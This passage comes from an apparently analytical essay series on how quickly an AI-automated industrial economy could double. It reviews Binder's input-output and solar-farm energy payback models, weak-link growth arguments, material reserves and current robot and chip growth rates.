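All these figures assume that robots would work exactly as people did in 2017, including in offices. In the third part of the series, Binder lets production methods change, but only to ones that exist or have existed.

Binder starts by removing everything industry buys for its workers. A mining company pays for lunches, office space, a payroll department and trucks with cabs for their drivers, and a company of robots would need none of these. If construction is quick, this change alone raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year, so industry doubles in nine and a half months. He is more confident in this change than in the others. He also assumes that AI managers could close about a third of the gap between average factories and the best ones, which get roughly 50% more output from the same inputs.

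Equipment could also be cheaper and wear out sooner. A machine's yearly cost to its owner is its price multiplied by the sum of two rates: the return the money could have earned elsewhere and the share of the machine that wears away each year. When money earns 5% a year, a \$100 machine that loses 3% a year costs \$8 a year, while a \$70 machine that does the same job but loses 20% costs \$17.50. If money put into new factories grew by 100% a year, the yearly costs would be \$103 and \$84, so the less durable machine would be the better buy. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years is a negligible part of the total stock for most of its life.

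The largest gains in growth rate come from old production methods. Binder calculated the free-labour growth rate from US tables going back to 1947 and found that it had more than halved since then. For seventy years, manufacturers have mostly improved production by giving each worker more and better machines, which raised both output per worker and the amount of machinery needed to make each tonne of steel. An automated economy can make its workers easily, so the speed at which it can copy itself depends on how much machinery it needs.

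Suppose a modern steel mill needs \$2 million of equipment and \$100,000 of labour a year, and an old mill with the same output needs \$1 million of equipment and \$500,000 of labour a year. At today's wages, the modern mill is much cheaper to run. Binder estimates, however, that about 15 cents' worth of robots and computers can replace a dollar of yearly wages. If both mills were automated this way, the old one would need \$1.075 million of capital in total and the modern one \$2.015 million, so the old mill could pay back its construction cost in about half the time.

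The 1947 economy alone would not be enough, because it had no robots or chips to buy. Binder therefore treats the economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as separate islands, and only the 2017 island can make robots and computers. The islands can trade goods that have changed little, such as electricity and aluminium, but each has to do its own construction. A computer program finds the cheapest source for each traded good. Of the 398 industries in the 2017 tables, 97 make products similar enough to compare with those of at least one earlier year.

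If the islands trade only goods that Binder could compare in physical units, and each drops its spending on human needs, the growth rate is 1.12 a year, a doubling in seven to eight months. Including every comparable good and all the other changes he could combine with them raises the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84, a doubling in under five months. The higher figures are less reliable because they compare many goods by inflation-adjusted value, which can hide changes in what a factory made. Binder's central range is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling in four to eight months.

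That range assumes full reinvestment and does not include a new estimate of depletion. If people consumed half the output, the range would be roughly eight to 16 months.

### Another route to one year

Davidson and Hadshar's starting figure of about a year rests on two rough calculations in Forethought's note. One uses figures for American manufacturing, which added \$2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using \$5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that pace, factories would take about two years to make goods worth as much as themselves. If new factories started producing as soon as they were finished, these figures would imply a doubling time of about 17 months.

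They then adjust the two-year estimate. It could be too short, because factories take time to build and about half the cost of making new equipment is human labour, which robots would not replace for free. But automated plants could run at night, and good AI management might make equipment two to four times as productive, so they settle on a year or less. This method is much simpler than Binder's, and it leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the manufacturers.

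Their other method, to which they give less weight, starts from a single robot. An American manual worker earns about \$40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours at twice the average productivity would do \$240,000 worth of work a year, so a \$100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. The whole economy would double more slowly, because the \$100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost. If that cost is normally spread over ten years of production but the number of robots doubles every year, each robot's share is about ten times larger than usual. Allowing for this and for the extra cost of building quickly, Davidson and Hadshar get a doubling time of one to two years, or about one year if AI also replaces the engineers and managers.

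Their agreement with Binder is not independent confirmation, because they credit him and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the manufacturing calculation, and Arnscheidt did early work on Binder's project. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, with people building them.

Binder lists several other estimates that assume full automation and are close to his, including one that the economist Robin Hanson published in 2001. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* reaches a compatible conclusion from the price of computing. If running an AI worker took about as much computation as a human brain performs, the number of AI workers could grow very fast even at today's prices. Epoch AI adds that other bottlenecks might appear soon after AI replaced human labour.

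For the first step of the procedure, the accounts therefore support a doubling time of about one year if industry reinvests all its output, and about two years if people consume half of it. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for an industry that has had time to redesign its factories.

### The case for slow growth

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two economists at Stanford, make the most careful argument for expecting growth to stay slow for decades, though they accept that AI may become extremely capable. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) describes production as a chain of tasks that all have to get done, so the weakest links limit total output.

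The strength of this effect depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited amounts of all the others can't make up for a missing one. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changed, output would multiply by

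(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. With that value, if AI did half of all paid work (about a third of the economy) instantly and for free, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the other two-thirds of the economy would go on as before.

They support this with a reconstruction of American growth since 1950. By their estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. Yet if businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened, however good the machines became at their old tasks. In their forecast based on this history, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every machine improved as fast as computers have, growth would approach 10% a year by 2040. The figure is 13% in a later version of the paper, according to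 Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), and at that rate the economy would still take between five and six years to double.

The historical evidence is weaker than the logic. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. But the logic doesn't depend on those numbers, and Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also concludes from it that growth speeds up substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist (2026), in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, finds this persuasive even assuming that AI keeps improving very rapidly.

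Binder disagrees with Jones and Tonetti less than their forecasts suggest. In the two economists' model, if machines can eventually do every task, output comes to depend on capital alone and growth explodes. Binder calculates what happens after that point. He argues that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation won't happen, which "may be right, but it is a claim about technology rather than economics".

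Much therefore depends on which tasks would still need people. Jones and Tonetti's examples are caring for a confused patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Only the wiring and perhaps the negotiating have much to do with making machines. An industry that expands by building more of itself doesn't need kindergartens, and it can design new buildings that robots can wire easily. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who expects robots to match human workers by around 2030, argues similarly and predicts that the weak links after that will be things like energy. Growth across the whole economy could stay modest while mines, factories and power plants multiplied.

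But nobody has shown that machines could do every industrial task, and even a few tasks that always need people would limit how far output could rise. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, if 5% of tasks always need people, output can rise only 3.6-fold, even if machines are infinitely productive at all the others. Binder's figure for the same share of tasks is larger, at 20-fold, mainly because he moves the displaced workers into the remaining jobs, while the 3.6-fold figure keeps the same number of people in them.

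Moving the workers is reasonable, at least for jobs that people can learn quickly. But the factor of 20 assumes that the remaining jobs employ a twentieth of today's workforce. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already do about 81% of the tasks in American business. If the permanent 5% is a share of all tasks, it is about a quarter of what people still do, and moving everyone into those tasks would increase the labour available for them only about fourfold. Moving workers would therefore allow between two and four doublings before labour became scarce again. At one doubling a year, engineers would have two to four years to automate the last tasks.

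If weak links only delay full automation, the warning time stays the same, because the fast doublings start later but take no longer. If industry overcomes the weak links one at a time, growth speeds up gradually, and people might notice the expansion while it is still slow.

The weak-link argument applies to materials as well as people. In the discussion under Forethought's note, one participant argues that raw materials have never held back growth, and that faster growth would put more labour and machinery into finding them. Mining is only about 1% of American output, which suggests that more ore would add little today, but an essential input's share of costs rises when it becomes scarce. If all mining, including oil and gas, needed 20 times as much equipment, Binder's main growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.17 a year, a doubling time of just over four years.

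Another objection concerns models in which capital can replace labour completely. In these models, output is proportional to capital raised to some power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* points out that growth continues at a constant rate only if the power is exactly 1. If the power is slightly lower, growth eventually dies away, and if it is slightly higher, output shoots off to infinity.

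Diminishing returns are a serious problem over the very long run, but a warning time spans only a limited number of doublings. If the initial doubling time were 12 months, the doubling time after ten doublings would be 17 months with a power of 0.95 and 24 months with a power of 0.9. Mildly diminishing returns would therefore lengthen the warning, but not from years to decades. They would matter more if industry ran short of something it couldn't make, such as land or rich ore, because the power might then fall well below 0.9.

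Growth might also be limited by demand, since companies make things to sell them. Binder replies that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, not counting new products made possible by cheaper production. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so ordinary demand could sustain the first few years of rapid growth.

It is not clear that consumer demand could sustain the rest of the growth. Ten times today's energy production would still be only about 0.1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Binder suggests that competition could drive later growth. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first will have about twice the industry of the second within two years. Once people have the goods they want, growth near the Von Neumann rate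 therefore depends on such competition or on some other reason to build industry that is unrelated to consumer demand.

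## Estimates from the energy cost of solar farms

Power plants take energy to build, so an industry can't expand faster than its energy supply allows. In Binder's example, a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day. Such panels can't double in number in less than about a week, even with unlimited robots, steel mills and land.

That is the limit if every megajoule goes into new panels. An economy that also runs smelters, data centres and homes on the same power grows more slowly:

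shortest doubling time = 0.69 × energy payback time ÷ share of energy spent on new power supply

If half the energy goes elsewhere, the panels in that example need two weeks to double.

An industry can exceed this limit for a while by using energy from other sources, as solar manufacturers once did. The energy they use, divided by the energy their panels produce, equals the growth rate multiplied by the payback time. According to pv magazine's *New research suggests PV industry is a net electricity producer* (2013), Michael Dale and Sally Benson of Stanford University found that five years earlier the solar industry had been using 75% more energy than its panels generated. It probably reached a surplus in 2012. Until then, other power plants supplied the difference, which they could not do in an economy that ran entirely on solar power.

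### Solar power today

Binder extends payback to every industry in the American tables. An industry's payback time is how long its equipment must run to make enough of the industry's product to replace that equipment, including the product its suppliers use. He assumes that robots do all the work, that factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, and that nobody spends anything on workers' needs. Under these assumptions, the payback time is 0.11 years for oil and gas extraction, 0.08 for power generation and 0.05 for steel. The whole economy could grow at a continuous rate of 1.15 per year, doubling in about seven months.

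When Binder replaces fossil fuels with electricity from large solar farms, the payback time for power generation rises to about 1.6 years, 20 times that of the next slowest industry. The economy's maximum growth rate falls to 0.48 a year, or one doubling about every 17 months. Fossil fuels allow faster growth, but only until the fuel runs short or the climate becomes intolerable.

Engineers who add up the energy used to build individual solar farms get similar results. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) estimates that a large farm takes 2.0 to 2.2 megawatt-hours to build per kilowatt of capacity. It would return that energy in 1.7 to 2 years in central Europe, and in 1 to 1.2 years in a desert, where the same panels produce nearly twice as much. Published payback times are often shorter because they count the fuel that other power stations would have needed to supply the same electricity,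 which contains two or three times as much energy as the electricity itself. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) defines payback this way. An economy without fuel-burning power stations has to count the electricity itself.

By Beck's figures, making a lithium-ion battery takes 300 to 700 times as much energy as it can hold, so storing 12 hours of average output in such batteries would add five to twelve months to the payback time. Adding this to Binder's payback time of 1.6 years means the power supply would take at least about 16 to 21 months to double, even if it used all its output to expand.

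### A solar farm designed to copy itself

Binder then asks how short the energy payback time could be if engineers designed a solar farm for rapid copying. Making its materials more efficiently would help only a little, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy. Using less material helps much more. Today's panels have glass and frames that protect them for 25 years, but in an industry that doubles every few weeks, almost every panel is new. Binder therefore designs everything to last one year.

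The panel is a plastic film that resembles the sheeting farmers lay over soil. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fix it with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, so each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. One layer captures visible light and the other infrared. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes 4.1 megajoules to make, mostly for the plastic and a coating that keeps water out.

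In a sunny place, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Binder assumes that the film converts 25% of it and that dust, heat and wiring waste a fifth of the result. That leaves 40 watts, or 3.5 megajoules a day, so the film generates the energy needed to make it in a little over one day. Copper cables and the converters that raise the voltage add 1.9 megajoules per square metre to the energy needed, which raises the time to 1.7 days.

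Building the lines to move the power takes far more energy than building the equipment to collect it. Binder uses bare aluminium conductors on steel towers, at 500,000 volts above and below ground potential. Building 1,000 kilometres of line takes 440 megajoules for each kilowatt of steady power it carries. A kilowatt delivers 86 megajoules a day, so the line returns that energy in five days. A line that carries power only in daylight needs about 2.5 times as much conductor, because it has to be thick enough for the midday peak.

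Binder chooses iron-air batteries to store energy for the night. Charging one turns iron ore into metallic iron, and discharging it lets the iron rust. Obtaining iron ore takes almost no energy, so the battery takes only 3.8 times as much energy to build as it stores, roughly a hundredth of Beck's figures for lithium-ion. Building enough batteries for one night adds about two days to the time the farm needs to generate the energy used to build it. The batteries return only 55% of the energy put into them, so the farm also needs about a third more panels.

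| Design | Energy payback | Shortest doubling time, counting factories | Shortest doubling time, counting factories and lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daytime only | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with batteries | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, daytime only | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, with batteries | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

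A solar farm with batteries, a long transmission line or both generates the energy used to build it all in 4 to 12 days. With a 3,000-kilometre line, this takes four to six weeks, so the farms and factories would have to stay fairly close together.

### Factories

The second column of the table leaves out the energy needed to make the smelters, film plants and trucks that build the farm. This omission hardly matters in a slow-growing economy, because the energy needed to make a smelter is spread over decades of output. In an economy that grows by a tenth per day, the average smelter is only ten days old and has produced very little, so the omission matters more.

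An aluminium smelting cell shows how to count this. Binder's version takes 2.6 terajoules to build and produces 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which takes 62 terajoules to make. After about 16 days, as much energy has gone into its aluminium as went into the cell. Binder calls this the breakeven time. For each process, he multiplies the breakeven time by the number of days that the process contributes to the farm's payback, and then adds up the results. For the farm with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre line, the sum is 154, and the full payback time in days is

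payback time = 10.4 + 154 × growth rate per day

The growth rate can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time. Solving for the two together gives a maximum growth rate of 0.054 a day, a payback time of 18.7 days and a doubling time of 13 days. Factories account for nearly half of that payback time. For the simplest design, which has no batteries or lines, they account for more than four-fifths, so an even thinner film would not help much unless the factories also became lighter.

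Anthropic's AI model Claude estimated the lightest plant that could do each job for a year, and these estimates are the least certain part of the calculation. Most of the plants would be one to six times lighter than their present equivalents. Binder's trucks improve the most, with a breakeven time a nineteenth of today's, because they would run around the clock. When he uses the capital of today's industries instead, his estimate rises from 13 days to 32.

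### Why delays take over

The formula for construction lags also applies to solar farms, and the effect depends on the growth rate multiplied by the lag. Suppose it takes three days to turn materials into a working farm. If the energy payback time is a year, the lag lowers the growth rate by less than 1%. The reduction is a fifth if the payback time is ten days and half if it is two days.

Beyond that point, better panels do little to speed up growth. Reducing the energy payback time from two days to one hour, a 48-fold improvement, would make growth only about four times faster, because the three days would remain.

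Binder estimates that the physical work could take a day or two on average if robots were abundant and every part arrived when needed. Most of that time goes to laying out a field and waiting for sunrise. Refining copper and nickel takes about a week, but those metals account for little of the energy used to build the farm. Transport could easily take longer than the manufacturing, because materials typically make two or three journeys between the mine and the finished farm, and each could add a few days. Binder finds that even if each journey took 12 days, all four designs could double in ten days to a month.

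That result depends on building most factories in two to three weeks and the hottest ones in up to five, again Claude's estimate. Binder's earlier estimate for ordinary factories built by robot crews was three to six months. With those construction times, the same equations give a doubling time of about 24 to 33 days, instead of 16, for the farm with batteries and a long line. If the factories also contained as much equipment as today's, a six-month construction time would lengthen the doubling time to about two months.

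### Which parts exist

Only small perovskite panels come close to the efficiency that Binder assumes. SMM's *Photoelectric conversion efficiency reached a record-breaking 26.2%* (2026) reports a record for a two-layer perovskite panel of 65 square centimetres, about the size of a playing card. The pv magazine article *Chinese scientists achieve record-breaking 24.0% efficieny for large-area perovskite solar modules* (2026) reports an efficiency of 22% for a panel of 0.72 square metres.

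Perovskite also decays. The panels in that report kept 96% of their efficiency after 2,200 hours of operation, about half the daylight hours in a year. *Modelling and predicting real-world lifetime of perovskite–silicon tandem solar cells* (Orooji, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) still describes long-term stability as a hurdle to selling cells that combine perovskite with silicon. TaiyangNews' *Outdoor Performance Of Perovskite Modules* reports that researchers have monitored two perovskite panels outdoors in northern Italy for a year, but these had glass on both sides, and two sheets of ordinary 2-millimetre glass weigh about 100 times as much as Binder's whole film.

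A short film lifetime would matter least in the fastest scenario. If farms doubled every 16 days and film failed after three months, only about 2% of the film would have reached that age. Lower efficiency would not change much either. At 20% efficiency instead of 25%, the film would take a day and a half to generate the energy used to make it.

Iron-air batteries are further from what the design needs. The California Energy Commission (2025) funded tests of Form Energy's kilowatt-scale prototype. Energy-Storage.news' *Google bets big on 30GWh of Form Energy's iron-air battery storage* reports that the company's first commercial system, in Minnesota, has delivered full power for more than 100 hours. Binder's batteries would have to discharge fully every night, so for the same stored energy they would deliver power about eight times as fast as Form Energy's. One of the catalysts in Binder's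 design has worked for only hundreds of hours in tests, though Binder thinks simpler catalysts would reduce the efficiency only from 55% to about 50%.

If iron-air batteries failed, lithium-ion ones could not replace them, because they would add months to an energy payback time of days. The solar farms could still run without storage. Binder's estimate for that case, 23 days with a long line, already includes the larger factories needed to do all the work in daylight. But at least part of the industry would need power at night. An aluminium smelter, for example, can't stop every evening, because the metal in it solidifies if the power is off for more than a few hours.

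Clouds and winter would also slow growth as solar farms spread beyond the sunniest land. Binder's estimate includes enough batteries for one night and assumes 200 watts per square metre, a figure for a sunny site. Beck finds that solar panels in central Europe often produce less than a third as much in winter as in summer, so farms there would take longer to generate the energy used to build them.

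### Caesium, tin and copper

The farms would also eventually run short of particular elements. Binder lists how much of each element the design with batteries and long lines would need. The table compares his figures with known reserves, the deposits that miners could work profitably today. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts, and the world now uses energy at a rate of roughly 18 TW.

| Element | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Output at which reserves run out | Share of land under panels |
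|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3.1 | 0.19 at most | 60 TW | 1.5% |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 70 TW | 1.7% |
| Tin | 12 | 6.0 | 480 TW | 12% |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 TW | 14% |
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 TW | 28% |

Caesium and iodine would run short first, before the farms reached 100 TW. That is only about two doublings from present energy use, and panels would then cover less than 2% of the land. Seawater contains far more iodine than the farms could use, but at a higher cost. Caesium is harder to replace, but only the perovskite needs it, and Binder expects designs without it to be possible. In *The resource demands of multi-terawatt-scale perovskite tandem photovoltaics*, Wagner, Suo and colleagues also name caesium as a critical material, along with indium and gold, which Binder's film does not use.

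Binder says tin becomes a constraint near 1,000 TW, though by his own figures the reserves would run out at about half that level. He doesn't discuss nickel, which would run short at nearly the same point.

His claim that copper would begin to run short only once farms covered most of the land is harder to reconcile with his table. He lists 1,500 million tonnes of known copper resources, a broader category than reserves. At 884 million tonnes per 1,000 TW, that is enough for only about 1,700 TW. His table equates covering all land with 6,000 TW, so known copper would run out with less than a third of the land covered.

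The true share is somewhat higher, because 6,000 TW is what the panels would produce before losses. With batteries and long transmission lines, delivering one watt takes about 1.5 watts of panels. Panels covering all the world's land would therefore deliver about 4,000 TW, even if Antarctica were as sunny as a desert. The design uses about 24 grams of copper per square metre of panel, so 1,500 million tonnes of copper would be enough for panels on 63 million square kilometres, or 43% of the land.

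Undiscovered copper probably explains the rest of the difference. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, a US Geological Survey summary, gives the same 1.5 billion tonnes of identified copper but estimates that another 3.5 billion tonnes are undiscovered. The total of 5 billion tonnes is close to the 5.3 billion needed for 6,000 TW in Binder's table. His statement is therefore right if miners find all the undiscovered copper, but not if they have only the deposits in his table. Aluminium could also replace much of the copper, as Flanagan notes for power cables and electrical equipment.

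The machines that use the electricity would need much more copper than the solar farms. Miners had extracted about 600 million tonnes of copper by 2015. At the recent rate of about 23 million tonnes a year, the total is now more than 800 million, and most of it is still in use. Today's economy runs on 18 TW, which solar farms of Binder's design could supply with only 16 million tonnes of copper. If the rest of industry kept today's proportions, identified copper would run out when the economy was about 2.5 times its present size, which is fewer than two doublings. Substitutes for copper in motors, buildings and machines therefore matter much more than the copper in solar farms.

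### Energy limits on nanotechnology

A thinner collector recovers the energy used to build it sooner, because each square metre contains less material but catches the same light. Microscopic machines are the extreme case. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculates how fast solar-powered machines floating in the air could copy themselves. ("Ecophagy" means consuming the living environment.) He assumes that building them takes 100 megajoules per kilogram and that they convert 10% of the light that falls on half their surface. A machine with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre would collect enough energy for a copy in about 3 to 15 hours. One a tenth as wide would need less than an hour and a half.

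Early machines might use energy much less efficiently. Freitas and Merkle calculate that their first design for a molecular assembler would use roughly 4 to 15 gigajoules per kilogram. With the same sunlight, such a machine would take between five days and three months to copy itself. In theory, nearly reversible chemistry could reduce the energy needed to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, but nobody knows how to design a machine that does this.

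The short times also apply only to machines that use energy where they collect it. Binder points out that nanotechnology would face the same limits on batteries and power lines as any other technology. Nanotechnology that had to store power overnight and send it across a country would take weeks to double. He can't rule out doubling in several days if it did everything locally.

Solar-powered growth stops being exponential once the machines intercept all the available light. In Freitas's example, the machines would then add the same mass each second, no matter how many there were. Solar farms would reach the same limit when they ran out of land.

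Machines that consumed living matter would not depend on sunlight, but they would give off heat. Freitas estimates that to keep the average surface temperature below 27 °C, their last doubling would have to take about four months, no matter how fast each machine could work. As they approached that limit, each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before. Machines that multiplied faster could finish sooner, but they would heat the planet past 27 °C, and above 100 °C they would boil the water in the organisms they were consuming.

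### From the power supply to the whole economy

The doubling time of nine to 23 days is a limit for the power supply alone, and the whole economy could take far longer to double. In Binder's calculation for the present fossil-fuelled economy, the slowest single industry, oil and gas extraction, could grow at a rate of up to 9 a year if it needed only its own product. The maximum for the whole economy is 1.15 a year, nearly eight times lower. Every industry also needs machines from other industries, and a limit calculated for one industry leaves out most of those needs.

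Rapidly copied solar farms would still speed up growth considerably. By a rough calculation, an economy that doubled once a year would use only about 4% of its electricity to build and replace them, even if each farm lasted just a year. In Binder's model, if energy were free and all other industries worked as they do now, the growth rate would be about 1.5 a year. The farms would therefore shorten the doubling time from 17 months to between five and six, if industry reinvested everything and construction were quick.

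The economy could double in weeks only if its other machines were redesigned as thoroughly as Binder redesigned the solar farm. He thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. A doubling time of two to four weeks is therefore a separate case to calculate in the first step of the procedure, and it assumes that robots and chips can multiply as fast as the power supply.

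The solar farm's voltage converters need silicon switches, which come from plants much like those that make computer chips. Silicon carbide would work better, but its crystals grow too slowly for an industry that doubles in weeks. Even the silicon plant takes 151 days to break even on energy, compared with 16 for the aluminium smelter. The switches account for about 1% of the energy that goes directly into the farm but more than 10% of the energy that goes into its factories.

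## The build-up from today's robots, data centres, chip plants and mines

All the doubling times so far are for an industry that already has the right mix of machines to reproduce itself. Even if robots could do every job tomorrow, most of the world's equipment would still be in hospitals, shops, offices and homes, and only a small part of it could make more equipment. Changing that mix would take years, and the second step of the procedure is to estimate how many.

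### Too few machines that make machines

*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares what the United States makes now with what it would make if it were growing at the maximum rate:

| Industry | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
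| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Machinery has to grow the most, from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, which means doubling about four more times than the economy as a whole. It can grow quickly at first because a large economy can divert plenty of steel and electricity to a small industry. In Binder's model, machinery and metals double within months. Power supply grows much more slowly because it is already a big industry, which leaves less to divert to it, and because power stations need a lot of equipment for what they produce. Binder therefore uses the output of utilities, mostly electricity, to measure the size of the whole economy.

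A simple formula gives a first idea of the delay. Suppose investors put a share *s* of GDP each year into a new, fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate *g*. If the sector needs *k* dollars of capital for each dollar of yearly output, it produces as much as the old economy after

time to first doubling = ln(1 + *gk*/*s*) / *g*

With *g* at 0.6 a year and *k* at 3, total output doubles in four and a half years if investors divert 13% of GDP, about what Americans now spend on buildings and equipment. If they divert only 0.1%, it takes twelve and a half years, so cutting investment 130-fold adds just eight years. The growth rate has a stronger effect. With *g* at 1.4 a year, roughly the middle of Binder's range for redesigned factories, and 13% of GDP diverted, the first doubling takes two and a half years.

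### Binder's timetable

The second part of Binder's series replaces this formula with a model of 71 groups of industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment which plants to run and which to build, while keeping people's consumption and foreign trade at their present levels. The planner's final goal hardly affects the timetable. Even a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in ten years should build machine tools first and shoe factories last. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey similarly heads for the motorway even if it is out of the way.

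The clock starts when robots and AI can do all the work. The table gives the years until utilities produce two, four and eight times as much as today:

| Assumptions | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, today's running hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing priced in, today's hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing priced in, around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

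The first doubling takes the longest because the planner spends much of it building up machinery and metals. By the third, the economy is close to its steady rate of about one doubling a year.

These figures leave out construction lags, and they assume that nobody's standard of living improves. Binder adds both complications to the around-the-clock case. In the next table, each cell gives the years until output has doubled, then the years until it has quadrupled:

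| Share of output saved | No lag | Six-month lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4, then 3.9 | 4.1, then 6.0 | 5.7, then 7.9 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. With half of output saved and a six-month lag, the second takes 2.3 years, about half as long as the first. Saving more than about 70% doesn't speed up growth, because the limit is then how fast the machinery makers can expand.

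Robot production does not limit the speed of the build-up. In the around-the-clock case, the number of robots passes 20 million around year four and reaches hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder compares these figures with Epoch AI's study of firms that supply robot parts, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged.

Scrapping things the economy no longer needs would shorten the first doubling by a few months at most, even if the planner could recover every component at full value. America has about \$50 trillion of buildings and equipment, much of it in housing, shops and offices. But people are still using most of it, and a house contains little that helps to build a smelter.

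The planner also knows from the first day what the economy will need years later, while real investors would hesitate. The first robot construction crews would be slower than experienced ones. But companies will probably have built many automated factories before machines can do every job. Binder mentions these effects but doesn't estimate them, so four to five years could be too short or too long. The estimate is for the United States. China makes more than half of the world's steel, so it would have less to change.

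### What is doubling now

The world's factories had 5 million robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That was 9% more than a year earlier, a rate that would double the number in about eight years. In 2025, Davidson and Hadshar wrote that the latest doubling had taken six years, so growth has slowed, if anything. The federation expects companies to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Even if no robots wore out, factories would have fewer than 8 million by the end of 2029.

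Humanoid robots are growing in number much faster, from a tiny base. TMTPost's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Counterpoint that companies will ship more than 50,000 in 2026, 210% more than in 2025. At that pace, yearly shipments double in a little over seven months. The forecast looks likely to be met, since DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports that Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months.

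Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are being shipped, however. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one global count of 19,100, Counterpoint's count of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. For self-replicating industry, how the robots are used matters more than the exact count. Tuoi Tre News' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) reports that the federation counted about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional work in 2025, less than half of the roughly 16,000 total that Counterpoint's growth figure implies for that year. According to DIGITIMES, most of the recent growth came from shops, theme parks and public places, and robots that greet visitors do not shorten industry's doubling time.

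| Quantity | Recent growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Factory robots in use | 9% in 2025 | 8 years |
| Professional service robots shipped per year | 24% in 2025 | 3 years |
| Humanoid robots shipped per year | 210%, forecast for 2026 | 7 months |
| World solar capacity | Doubled from 2021 to 2024 | 3 years |
| Electricity used by data centres | About 12% a year up to 2024 | 6 years |
| Computing power of Nvidia's AI chips | Epoch AI's estimate from early 2025 | 10 months |

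The figure for service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, also comes from the International Federation of Robotics (2026). More recent evidence on computing comes from spending. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies invested \$380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Spending is a poor measure of physical growth because higher prices can account for part of any increase.

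All of these quantities depend on human labour and on suppliers that grow far more slowly. People assemble the robots, install the solar panels and build the data centres. Solar manufacturers buy aluminium and glass from industries that grow by a few percent a year, and Nvidia buys its most advanced chips from other companies' plants. The fastest doublings are possible only because those industries are still small. Fifty thousand humanoid robots, at about 80 kilograms each, weigh as much as the cars the world's factories make in 15 minutes. AI investment is already too large to keep doubling for long. Three more doublings after 2026 would take it to about \$6 trillion a year, or a fifth of American GDP.

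So the seven-month doubling of humanoid shipments is no evidence that industry could double that fast. But it would become relevant if it lasted. If shipments kept tripling every year, companies would have made about 20 million humanoids by the end of 2031, the number Binder's model reaches about four years after full automation.

### AI in charge of human workers

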